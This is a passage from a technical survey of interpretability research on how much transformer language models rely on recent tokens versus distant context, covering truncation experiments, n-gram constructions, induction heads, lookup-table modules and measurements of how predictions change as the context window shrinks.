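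Word identity accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between tokens. Grammatical class accounted for 1% to 3%, and the combination of word and class for another 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% was specific to the context. These figures appear to be for the deepest layer of each model.

If a single-token state contained only the part due to the word, these shares would give a centred cosine of 0.44 to 0.62 with the full-context state. If it also contained a context part as large as the full-context state's but unrelated to it, the cosine would be 0.19 to 0.38. In both cases, the current token alone would approximate the full-context state poorly, which is consistent with the large difference between one token and five in the DeepMind experiment.

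The context share includes the effect of the immediately preceding word, so it does not isolate long-range context. It may also be higher than for an average word, because the selected words are ones people use in more than one way. The analysis rescales each dimension of the hidden state to keep a few with very large values from dominating, so its percentages are only roughly comparable with cosine similarities.

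### Do early layers specialise in nearby tokens?

One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that its graph shows no specialisation. The curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel, so the commenter concluded that the model takes in tokens five to ten places back in the same layers as the nearest five. The curve for one token falls more steeply, which shows that the nearest tokens matter most. It does not show that the model takes them in first, because all three curves begin to fall immediately.

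One author replied that five and ten tokens back are both short range, typically within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers use context from 100 tokens back less than later layers do, and parallel curves for five and ten tokens are consistent with that.

The commenter pointed out that everything missing from the ten-token run is more than ten tokens away. Most of the fall in that curve happens in the early layers, so most of the longer-range reading seems to happen there too. If "local" was meant to include distances well beyond ten tokens, the post should have shown longer truncations.

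The commenter is right that the ten-token curve is the one that matters. If early layers processed only local text, the curve would stay at 1 for the first three to six of the 32 layers and then fall. It is below 1 after the first layer, so the strict version of the hypothesis is false. The team accepts this and calls the result a soft specialisation.

The curves can't show whether even a soft specialisation exists, because the fall in cosine is not proportional to how much distant information a layer reads. Suppose a layer adds a component of length 3 from distant text, at right angles to a state of length 10. The cosine between the states with and without this component is 0.96. If the state has length 30, the same addition gives a cosine of 0.995. Hidden states grow longer with depth in many models, so later layers could read as much distant text as early ones while barely lowering the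 curve.

A curve can also fall at a layer where attention brings in no new distant information. If an early layer picks up a little distant information, later feed-forward networks may compute more from it, and the two runs will then diverge at that position. The commenter acknowledged this problem for the later layers. After the first layer, distant information can also arrive through nearby tokens, so even knowing which layer it arrives at would not tell us how far back that layer's heads attend.

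Running the same experiment with 30, 100 and 300 tokens would at least show whether text at those distances starts to affect the hidden states at later layers. The commenter suggested measuring how far back each attention head attends, but noted that this would include weight that a head places on a token only because its weights must add up to one. Patching truncated-context states into all positions after a given layer, as described above, would test whether the layers up to that point need distant text.

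Another possibility is to change the distant text instead of removing it. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) perturbs the beginning of a text and uses cosine similarity to measure how much the hidden states of later tokens change. If the perturbation preserves the text's length, later tokens keep their positions, and a full stop late in the text does not become the first one.

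### More varied states, up to a point

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured how varied the hidden states are at different positions. They ran Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 texts from the Pile, each at least 1,024 tokens long, and saved the hidden states at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024.

For each layer and position, they trained a binary autoencoder, a small network that turns a hidden state into a list of units that are either on or off and then rebuilds the state from them. The training penalises both unnecessary variety in the units and correlations between them. If unit i is on in a fraction x_i of the texts, the estimated entropy of the states is

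$$H=-\sum_i x_i\log_2 x_i$$

Entropy here is the number of bits needed to specify which of the possible states occurred. The estimates were accurate in a test on artificial vectors with known entropies of up to 512 bits.

In Llama, the entropy at each layer increased with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off after more tokens. All the estimates were below 700 bits, for hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has an implicit context window, wider in deeper layers, and that the model discards or distorts information that exceeds it.

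This result is closely related to truncation, because the state at position k is computed from only k tokens and is in effect a truncated-context state with n = k. If entropy stops growing at k, then k tokens are enough to produce states as varied as those produced by 1,024 tokens. Entropy levels off at later positions in deeper layers, which fits the DeepMind finding that a few tokens approximate the early layers best.

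However, states can be equally varied without being the same. For example, a layer that stored only the first token of the text at every position would have constant entropy from the first position onwards, yet its state at position 1,000 would depend entirely on a token 999 places back. A context window in the ordinary sense is therefore only one possible explanation of the levelling-off. Cho and colleagues say that they have no evidence that the windows are contiguous, and that new information may overwrite only part of what the model stored about an old token.

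Their other experiment shows that more context can even reduce entropy. They gave the model film reviews to classify by sentiment, with varying numbers of solved examples before each review. More examples improved accuracy and lowered the entropy at the last token. The examples seem to have worked by removing information irrelevant to the task.

The positions also double at each step, so the point where entropy levels off is known only to within a factor of about two. The binary code may also omit some information. When Cho and colleagues compressed states by keeping only the most informative units, the rebuilt states' cosine similarity to the originals ranged from 0.68 at layer 5 to 0.82 at layer 14.

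Distant context may also occupy only a small part of the hidden state. *The residual stream has a geometry of time* measures the timescale of individual directions in the residual stream, roughly the number of tokens over which a value persists. Ninety per cent of random directions had a timescale of one token or less, so they carried almost nothing from one position to the next. Among directions found by searching for slow ones, the 90th percentile was 17 tokens. About 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the total excess over random directions.

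A slow direction does not have to encode distant context, since a text about cooking contains many similar words whose embeddings alone could keep a value steady. But if much of the longer-range information is in a few dozen directions, removing it might hardly change a cosine computed over one or two thousand dimensions, even though later layers could use that information, as they would for "heron" in the password sentence.

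### How far the results extend

All of these measurements come from small models. The largest is Pythia 2.8B, if that was the model in the DeepMind experiment, and the newest is Llama 3.2-1B, from 2024. GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama all show local similarity, so it is probably not specific to one model family. The results are much weaker evidence about the large models of 2025 and 2026, which have many more layers for combining information.

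Dooms and Wilhelm expect the last token's contribution to the hidden state to remain the most important part for reconstructing that state, though they concede that its importance may shrink in deeper models and longer contexts. Their prompts had only 128 tokens, and the entropy study covers positions only up to 1,024. At token 100,000 of a long document or program, far more earlier text could matter, and these experiments do not show how much of it would affect the hidden state.

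Some newer models also restrict certain layers to a sliding window and let only the others attend to the whole text. This design partly determines the depth at which distant information arrives, so such a model's similarity curve could differ from Pythia's even if both had learned to use context in much the same way.

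## Which parts of the network handle recent tokens, and which bring in the rest?

If a few recent tokens are enough to approximate a hidden state, much of the computation at that position must depend only on those tokens. Attention heads that attend to nearby tokens can do part of this computation, and feed-forward neurons that respond to particular combinations of tokens can do the rest. Other heads attend to matching content anywhere in the text, so no fixed window can replace them.

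### Computing a trigram exactly

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string the same probability. Their n includes the predicted token, so their trigram model predicts from two tokens. The simplest construction for it uses one layer with two attention heads. If the text ends in "password is", it works as follows:

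1. At the position of "is", one head puts all its weight on "is" itself and the other puts all its weight one position back, on "password". A head can pick out a fixed distance if every position has its own vector of length 1. Its query at position i is the vector for position i − 1, and the dot product of that query with the position vectors reaches its maximum of 1 only at i − 1.
2. Each head copies the identity of the token it found, as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary.
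3. A feed-forward layer recognises the pair. It can do this with one neuron for each possible pair of tokens a and b:

$$z_{ab}=\max(0,\;x_a+y_b-1)$$

Here x_a is 1 if the previous token is a, and y_b is 1 if the current token is b. The neuron outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

4. The output weights of the neuron for "password is" contain the log-probability of every possible next token after that pair. Softmax turns them back into the trigram model's probabilities.

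Svete and Cotterell also give constructions with other numbers of heads and layers. Most use hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Sparse attention is a smoother version that can still give most positions a weight of exactly zero.

| Construction | For a trigram | For any n | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, several heads | 2 heads, 1 layer | n − 1 heads, 1 layer | None |
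| Hard attention, several layers | 1 head, 2 layers | 1 head, n − 1 layers | None |
| Hard attention, single head and layer | 1 head, 1 layer | 1 head, 1 layer | A more complex final network, and more digits of precision for longer texts |
| Sparse attention, several heads | 2 heads, 1 layer | n − 1 heads, 1 layer | Position values that grow without limit |

In the version with several layers, every head copies from the position immediately before its own, and information from earlier tokens is passed along one layer at a time, as it is with a sliding window. A long n-gram can therefore depend on heads that never attend more than one token back. Svete and Cotterell conclude that we can't tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model by examining its components individually, for example by checking where each head attends.

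These proofs show what a transformer can represent, and Svete and Cotterell do not claim that trained models work this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the trigram construction needs about a billion pair neurons, while real feed-forward layers have thousands or tens of thousands, so a trained model is unlikely to contain an exact copy. Ordinary softmax attention also gives every position some weight, so a real head can only approximate attending to a single position at a fixed distance. A trained model would have to reserve neurons for a small selection of n-grams and handle the others by what they have in common.

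### How the first layer joins word pieces

The clearest case of local computation is detokenisation, which combines the pieces of a word or name into a representation of the whole. GPT-2, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece means much without the other. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of detokenisation in GPT-2's first-layer weights, without running the model on any text.

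This is possible because the first layer's input is so simple: a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Before softmax, a head's attention score from position i to position j is, up to a constant that makes no difference,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where W and b come from the head's weights and σ from the layer's normalisation. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One contains only the two token embeddings, so it shows which earlier tokens the head favours for a given current token. Two others contain only position vectors.

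Kamoda and colleagues computed the token term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores " sap" highest of the 50,257 tokens and "Al" second, which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", its top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

To test this more generally, they checked whether each head gives its highest scores to the tokens that most often precede the current one in OpenWebText. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a ranking unrelated to these frequencies and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, and eight of the 12 heads were above 0.5. Head 1 averaged 0.40 because it gives its highest scores to tokens identical to the current one.

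One position term rises steadily towards the current position and the other oscillates, but after softmax their sum puts most of the weight on the nearest tokens. On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the tokens just before position 500, as expected from its weights. It therefore resembles a loose version of the fixed-distance head in the trigram construction, because it prefers close tokens and, among them, the ones that often come before the current token.

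The analysis covers only GPT-2 and shows which tokens the first layer combines, but not what later layers do with them. Its strength is that it does not depend on a choice of prompts.

### Neurons for particular tokens and phrases

Trained models also have a counterpart to the second half of the construction, the neurons that recognise particular combinations. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so it is easy to record when each one is on.

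A neuron counts as a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it is active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurs. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and " titles".

Each layer of that model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that lower layers do not. Voita and colleagues report the same pattern for bigrams and trigrams, with an even wider gap between large and small models.

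An active detector adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. One detector for "weather" raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. For more than 80% of the token detectors, the added direction points away from the token they detect. This helps turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next, though in GPT-2 and Gemma the current token remains recognisable deep into the network.

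Voita and colleagues searched for n-gram detectors only in the first half of each network, where many neurons were inactive on all the text they tried and the others responded to few inputs. They found detectors there, but their results don't show how many are in the second half.

### A small subnetwork that predicts from one token

A neuron that responds to a token might still have little effect on the prediction. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) instead searched trained GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions on its own. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so in principle it doesn't require attention to earlier tokens.

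One study kept a model's weights fixed and trained a mask to select a small set of them that would make the model match bigram probabilities when the unselected weights were set to zero. The mask did not apply to the embeddings and normalisation weights, which stayed in place.

In every transformer tested, the subnetwork's surprisal, or negative log-probability, for each token had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram model's. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the transformer's size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings, fewer than two million, reached 0.959. The correlation for the full Pythia 1B was only 0.632, so it does much more than predict from the current token.

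The largest share of the bigram subnetworks' weights lies in the first feed-forward layer. The first layer also makes the clearest change in the hidden states, from representing the current token to representing the next. In GPT-2 large, Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the final ones. The typical rotation in these maps fell from 70.5 degrees for the embeddings to 46.3 degrees after the first layer. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this early change, while random subnetworks of the same size mostly don't.

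The search also favours the first feed-forward layer in a model with random, untrained weights. This weakens the evidence from the subnetwork's location, which may be due to the architecture or the search itself. However, the subnetworks in untrained models match the bigram probabilities less well, and removing the subnetwork from a trained model makes it produce incoherent text that repeats one frequent token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network has almost no effect.

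The subnetwork also spreads out during training. In the final version of Pythia 1B, 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights are in attention layers. For a subnetwork of 500,000 weights, the correlation peaks at 0.949 early in training and falls to 0.919 by the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model later reuses some of these weights for more complex predictions.

### Replacing local work with a lookup table

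If early layers use much of their computation to process common short phrases, a lookup table of those phrases should free that computation for other uses. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Engram, a module developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram uses the last two and the last three input tokens, including the current one, as keys (n = 2 and n = 3). It fetches a learned vector for each key and adds the result to the residual stream.

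A complete table would be too large, so Engram uses hashing: a fixed formula converts each n-gram into a row number, and different n-grams sometimes share a row. Eight separate tables for each n make it unlikely that two n-grams collide in all of them. A gate between 0 and 1 then scales the fetched vector:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t\cdot\bar k_t}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, h̄ is the normalised hidden state, k̄ is a normalised transformation of the fetched vector, and d is the length of both vectors. The gate lets the model ignore a phrase that doesn't fit the context. In examples, it opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

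Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. One model had fewer experts and used the 5.7 billion parameters this saved for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Its validation loss was 1.622, compared with 1.634 for the other model, and it scored 55.9 rather than 50.9 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

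The Engram model's states also developed in earlier layers than the baseline's. When Cheng and colleagues converted each layer's states directly into predictions, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones in the Engram model than in the baseline. They also compared the two models using CKA, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of states matches the pattern within another. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline.

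This suggests the ordinary model needs several layers to assemble what a table can supply in one step. But the CKA comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so the shift is probably smaller for ordinary text. Similar patterns of states also don't prove the two layers do the same job, although Cheng and colleagues call them functionally equivalent.

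Processing that uses only nearby tokens can still take six layers. In an example from earlier work, a model reads the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", which is about five tokens long. Its hidden state at "Wales" decodes to a description of a country in the first two layers, of a royal title by layer 4 or 5, and of Diana herself only at layer 6.

The table works best near the start of the network, but not in the first layer. In a smaller, 12-layer model, adding a single table at layer 2 reduced the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, while placing it at layer 1 or in deeper layers gave worse results. Cheng and colleagues explain that the network has already done much of the local work by the deeper layers, and that the table's gate works poorly at layer 1 because attention has not yet brought in context. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 gave the lowest loss, 1.768.

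With its tables switched off, the trained 27-billion-parameter model kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on C3, a reading test whose answers are in the passage. This fits the idea that facts about common names depend on short keys while reading depends on attention to the text. However, the model had learned to rely on its tables, so the result doesn't show where a model without them would store the same facts.

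Engram also improved retrieval from long texts, even though its keys are at most three tokens long. For a fair comparison, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier version of the Engram model with the same loss as the baseline, then gave both models the same training on long texts. With 32,000 tokens of context, the Engram model was more accurate than the baseline at finding several requested items (97.0% versus 84.2%) and at following chains of variable assignments (87.2% versus 77.0%), but slightly less reliable at finding a single item. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tables free attention heads from local work. This is plausible, but we can't tell from test scores alone what the heads do differently.

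DeepSeek has since used the design at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters and keys of two, three and four tokens. Its Engram modules are also at the second and fifteenth layers, but the developers chose these positions to balance memory use during training, so the placement is not further evidence of where the network processes recent tokens.

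### Where any fixed window fails

Consider two invented texts, again counting each word and punctuation mark as one token:

- "Odile Marsh rang at noon. The clerk wrote down the full name Odile"
- "Odile Finch rang at noon. The clerk wrote down the full name Odile"

The next token should be "Marsh" in the first text and "Finch" in the second, but the last twelve tokens are the same in both. Anything that depends only on those tokens must make the same prediction for both texts. If the texts are equally common, the lowest average loss it can achieve is 0.69, by giving each surname a probability of 0.5. With 100 equally likely surnames, the lowest possible loss is 4.6. A larger window would solve this case, but it would also be too short if a few more sentences separated the two mentions of Odile.

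A transformer can solve it at any distance within its context using two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at every position copies the identity of the previous token. The state at "Marsh" now records that "Odile" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a head at the final "Odile" searches for a position whose previous token was "Odile". It finds "Marsh", attends to it and raises the probability of "Marsh" as the next token.

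The second head is called an induction head. The first is the fixed-distance head from the trigram construction, so the mechanism combines a local step with a search through the whole text. At "Marsh", the first step records only information from "Marsh" and the token before it. Early hidden states could therefore closely match their truncated versions and still contain all the information the second head uses.

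The induction head in effect builds a small n-gram table from the current text. The table's probabilities are ratios of counts, as in a corpus n-gram model, but the counts come from that text instead of the training data. In the first text, this gives "Marsh" a probability of 1 after "Odile". A corpus table would predict whatever most often follows "Odile" in the training data, so its prediction would be the same for both texts.

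In-context n-gram matching therefore uses a short key but may need text from thousands of tokens back. This is why truncation removes "heron" in the password sentence but keeps the key "password is". Svete and Cotterell cite other researchers' evidence that heads in several layers of trained models work together to match n-grams this way.

### Retrieving a fact on request

Often there is no earlier phrase to match. *Look Before You Leap* includes stories followed by questions such as "What is the city of the story?", with answers such as "Valencia". The model has to work out what kind of answer is needed and then find it in the story.

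The experiment copies the state at the final position from one prompt into a run on another. It covers 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and 15 datasets that include question answering, translation, variable binding and induction. The prompts are partly machine-generated and each answer is a single token. The analysis leaves out model-task pairs with accuracy of 70% or less.

Pythia 2.8B answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story when the final position's state was copied from the first prompt into the second at layer 15 or 16 of 32, and it was as accurate as it normally is. If the first question was about the city and the second story took place in Paris, it answered "Paris". The state at the final position therefore contains the question halfway through the network. The answer arrives from the story by about layer 27.

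The same effect appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. In these, swapping at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. For most models, the best layer was earlier for induction tasks than for the others, which makes sense if the request is only a copy of recent tokens. But in Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task. Large models also did not show the effect clearly on the most abstract induction task.

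These experiments support a division between preparing a request and retrieving the answer, but this doesn't exactly match the division between local and distant text. The swap still worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. When the question comes first, the request depends on distant text, so even a middle-layer state can depend on far more than the last few tokens. The experiments also changed only the final position. Other positions may take in distant information earlier, which the final position can then use.

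The division is also hard to trace to particular heads. In Pythia 2.8B, *Look Before You Leap* found some heads that help retrieve the city only when it has a certain name, such as "Cusco". Retrieval happens at similar depths for different inputs, but different components may perform it.

### Are n-gram detectors confined to early layers?

One comparison seems to conflict with the idea that early layers are the ones that handle recent tokens. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for n-gram detectors in GPT-2 and Mamba by counting internal components whose activity correlates with particular n-grams, such as "as a result". Mamba is a family of language models that carry a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of using attention.

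In small Mamba models, these detectors were mostly in the early layers, while in larger ones they were more common in the middle layers. In GPT-2 they were spread fairly evenly across all layers. Mohan and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which gives every transformer layer direct access to all preceding tokens, whereas Mamba has to build up its representation of a phrase step by step.

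"Early layers are local" can mean that early hidden states depend mostly on recent tokens, which the similarity curves partly support. It can also mean that the network handles recent tokens only in its early layers, but the GPT-2 result is evidence against this. The first can be true without the second, because a late layer may respond to a recent phrase such as "as a result" at the same position where it uses a name from three pages earlier.

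Other evidence counts against the second meaning. In OPT, each layer in the first half of the network mostly detects n-grams that earlier layers don't, and Pythia's bigram subnetworks spread to more layers during training. Cheng and colleagues got their best result when they placed part of the Engram table halfway through a 12-layer network.

The even spread in GPT-2 is also compatible with Chang and Bergen's finding that the model's first feed-forward layer is especially important. Mohan and colleagues measured correlation, and a component in a late layer can correlate with a phrase because an early layer detected it and the result is still in the residual stream. Counting such components doesn't show how much each contributes to the prediction. One of their main plots is also labelled as showing single tokens, so it provides little evidence about longer phrases.

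The comparison also could not have shown that GPT-2's early layers depend on distant text, because it searched for responses to short patterns. A component that responds reliably to "as a result" may or may not also respond to something a thousand tokens back.

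## Does a short context give the same prediction?

Even if most of a model's computation uses only nearby tokens, the model may still need one word from much earlier in the text to predict the next. Dooms and Wilhelm considered three tokens enough to approximate GPT-2 small's hidden states, but they warn that the approximate states do not give a similar loss or accuracy, and they don't report the size of the gap. Other researchers have shortened the input and measured how the prediction changes, usually with windows much longer than three tokens. Whether a hundred tokens are enough depends on what counts as the same prediction.

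### Why some changes to the hidden state matter more than others

Suppose truncation changes the score of each token v by δ_v. If the changes are small, the KL divergence from the full-context prediction to the truncated one is approximately

$$D\approx\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\,(\delta_v-\bar\delta)^2,\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_v p_v\,\delta_v$$

where p_v is the probability of token v given the whole text. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, because δ_v then equals its average. Changing the scores of very unlikely tokens has almost none, because p_v is tiny.

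For example, suppose truncation moves the scores of two tokens apart by 1 and leaves all the others alone. If the full model gave each of the two a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.12. If it gave each 0.0005, the divergence is about 0.0001, even though the hidden state may have changed by the same amount. The password sentence resembles the first case because the full model gives "heron" a high probability.

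The KL divergence also depends on the squares of the changes, so halving every change divides the divergence by four. Many small shifts in the prediction can therefore add up to very little divergence.

### What the missing text costs

Shortening the input can raise the loss because the earlier text contained information that the last n tokens lack, or because the model makes poor use of a short input. A derivation in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) separates the two. Let P be the true distribution of the next token given all the preceding text, P_n the best possible prediction from the last n tokens, and Q_n the model's prediction from the same n tokens. On average over texts,

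$$D(P\,\|\,Q_n)=\big[H(P_n)-H(P)\big]+D(P_n\,\|\,Q_n)$$

The entropy H is the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve given that much text. The part in square brackets is therefore a property of the language, so no improvement to the network could remove it. In the two texts about Odile, H(P) is 0 at the surname and H(P_n) is 0.69 for n = 12, so the whole 0.69 comes from the missing text.

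Cífka and Liutkus measured the loss at every context length from 1 to 1,023 tokens for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have between 117 million and 6.1 billion parameters. They used eight English documents totalling 20,672 tokens, including fiction and an online manual. Most of the gain came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. In GPT-J, the loss for most parts of speech levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens.

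Proper nouns were an exception. They were the hardest kind of word to predict from a short context, but their loss fell below that of common nouns at 162 tokens and kept falling as the context grew. This makes sense if a name is hard to guess the first time but easy to repeat once it is in the context.

### The shortest context that gives the right token

A loss curve averages over positions, so it doesn't show how many tokens each prediction needs. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured this for individual positions. They define the minimal context length as the smallest number of final tokens with which a model meets two conditions:

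- Its most likely next token is the one that actually comes next in the text.
- The probability of that token is at least 0.2 higher than that of the second most likely token.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B on six datasets. Three contain shorter texts (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia), and they used the first 1,000 tokens of each text. The other three contain US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens of context. They took 100 documents from each dataset and 100 positions from each document, and used only positions where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the whole text.

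They then hid the earlier text with an attention mask, which leaves the position numbers unchanged. The search started with the last 32 tokens. If the prediction failed, they widened the window by 16 tokens for the shorter texts or 64 for the longer ones, and tried again.

For 75% to 80% of positions, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough to give the same prediction, though one passage of the paper gives the share as 80% to 90%. In the long texts, 96 tokens was the second window tried, so about three quarters of the predictions passed on the first or second attempt. The number of positions that needed a given minimum context fell roughly as a power of that context's length. It fell more slowly in the long texts, where more predictions depended on a distant passage.

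The pattern held in eight languages, in medical and mathematical texts, in Python code, and for Llama models of different sizes. It also held with a smaller confidence margin. It seems to be a robust description of when these models can get the right token from a short context.

The finding that 75% to 80% of predictions need only short context excludes positions where the model was wrong or unsure, so it may not hold for all predictions. The share could be higher or lower at those positions. Some may be hard because nothing in the text determines the next token, so a longer context would not help. At others, the earlier text may change the probabilities of many plausible tokens without making any one of them much more likely than the rest.

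The search also gives no information about n = 3 or n = 5, because it assigns a minimal context length of 32 to a token that needs two preceding tokens and to one that needs thirty. Vakilian and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between whole words, first pieces of words and later pieces, although a later piece should often be easy to predict from the pieces just before it. Their method could not detect this advantage if it lies within the last 32 tokens.

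A short context can also pass the test but give a different prediction from the whole text. Suppose a model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2 based on the last 32 tokens, but assigns the correct token 0.95 based on the whole text. The minimal context length is 32, yet the rest of the text reduces the loss from 0.92 to 0.05.

### The same token or the same distribution?

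Vakilian and colleagues also have a version of the measure that compares whole distributions and doesn't need to know the correct token. It is the shortest context whose prediction is within a chosen Jensen-Shannon distance of the full-context prediction. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, the distance is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logs, at most 0.83. The paper tests limits of 0.2 and 0.1 for counting two predictions as the same. For a choice between two tokens, changing the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20% gives a distance of 0.10. Changing them to 67% and 33% instead gives 0.20, and many people would not call that the same prediction.

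Far fewer positions passed this test. The table compares the two measures for Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset and window | Correct, confident token | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports, up to 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles, up to 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia, up to 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

The second measure doesn't require a correct answer, so it can include positions that the first leaves out. This may explain part of the difference between the shares, but the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.95 shows that they could differ even over the same positions.

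With a limit of 0.2, short contexts were still the most common. With a limit of 0.1, the distribution of required lengths was much flatter. For shorter texts, mainly those of up to 200 tokens, it became U-shaped, with many predictions needing either a small part of the text or nearly all of it. Predictions from long texts rarely needed every token.

In these experiments the windows were percentages of the text, starting at 10%. For a text of 7,000 tokens, the shortest window was 700 tokens, which is long for an n-gram. When the team used fixed steps of 50 tokens instead, short windows were again the most common result, though the tendency was weaker than for the minimal context length.

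The result also depends on the decoding method, the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. If the model always outputs its most likely token, each distribution puts all its weight on one token, so the distance is either 0 or the maximum. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 then makes no difference, and short contexts dominated under both limits.

The main experiments used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. This can exaggerate a small change. If the top token has a probability of 0.91 with the whole text, only that token is kept. If it has 0.89 with the short text and the next token has 0.05, both are kept. After rescaling, the distance between the two predictions is about 0.14, enough to fail the stricter test. Predictions restricted to the top five or ten tokens also gave flatter results, so the 90% cut-off cannot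 be the whole explanation.

A program that always picks the most likely token could therefore often use a window of about a hundred tokens. But an explanation of the model's prediction has to reproduce its probabilities, which requires a longer window at most positions.

### How much does doubling the window gain?

Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how fast the difference shrinks as the window grows. The quantity that decays is the total variation distance between the predictions from the whole text and from its last w tokens:

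$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p_v-q_v|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move from some tokens to others to turn one prediction into the other. Kim used 100 passages of 1,024 tokens from classic books and another 100 from Python code, with windows of 2 to 256 tokens. The distance fell roughly as a power of the window length,

$$\mathrm{TV}_w\propto w^{-\alpha}$$

so doubling the window multiplies it by 2 to the power −α.

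| Model | α, books | Factor per doubling | α, Python | Factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

For the smallest model on books, doubling the window removes about a quarter of the remaining distance from the full-context prediction, and halving that distance takes a window nearly five times as long. Going from 2 tokens to 256 still leaves about 12% of the original distance. If the decay were exponential, each added token would remove the same fraction of the remaining distance, which would soon be negligible. These results show no window length beyond which the earlier text stops mattering.

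Longer passages gave a similar result. With 16,500 tokens of text from books and windows of 256 to 8,192 tokens, the exponent was 0.36. Kim does not claim that the decay is exactly a power law, because another slowly falling curve fits some of the data slightly better. It is safer to conclude that the decay is slower than exponential. Changing the position numbers hardly affected the exponent, which was 0.437 when the tokens kept their original numbers and 0.438 when they didn't.

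The exponent was lower for code than for books in every model. Kim suggests that variables, imports and open blocks from far back in a program stay slightly relevant to many later tokens. The exponent also rose with size in the Qwen2.5 models, although a compressed 7B version reached only 0.57, about the same as the 3B model. Cífka and Liutkus likewise found that distant tokens mattered less to larger models, and suggest that greater capacity may let a model rely more on shorter contexts. These results are for small models, and the exponent shows how fast the distance falls but not how large it is at the start.

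As the context grows, average loss approaches its full-context value faster than the predicted distribution does. Kim tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on books, keeping only the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. Doubling the number of tokens roughly halved the extra loss, which followed a power law with an exponent of 1.05. At 512 tokens, perplexity was within 3% of its full-context value of 13.2.

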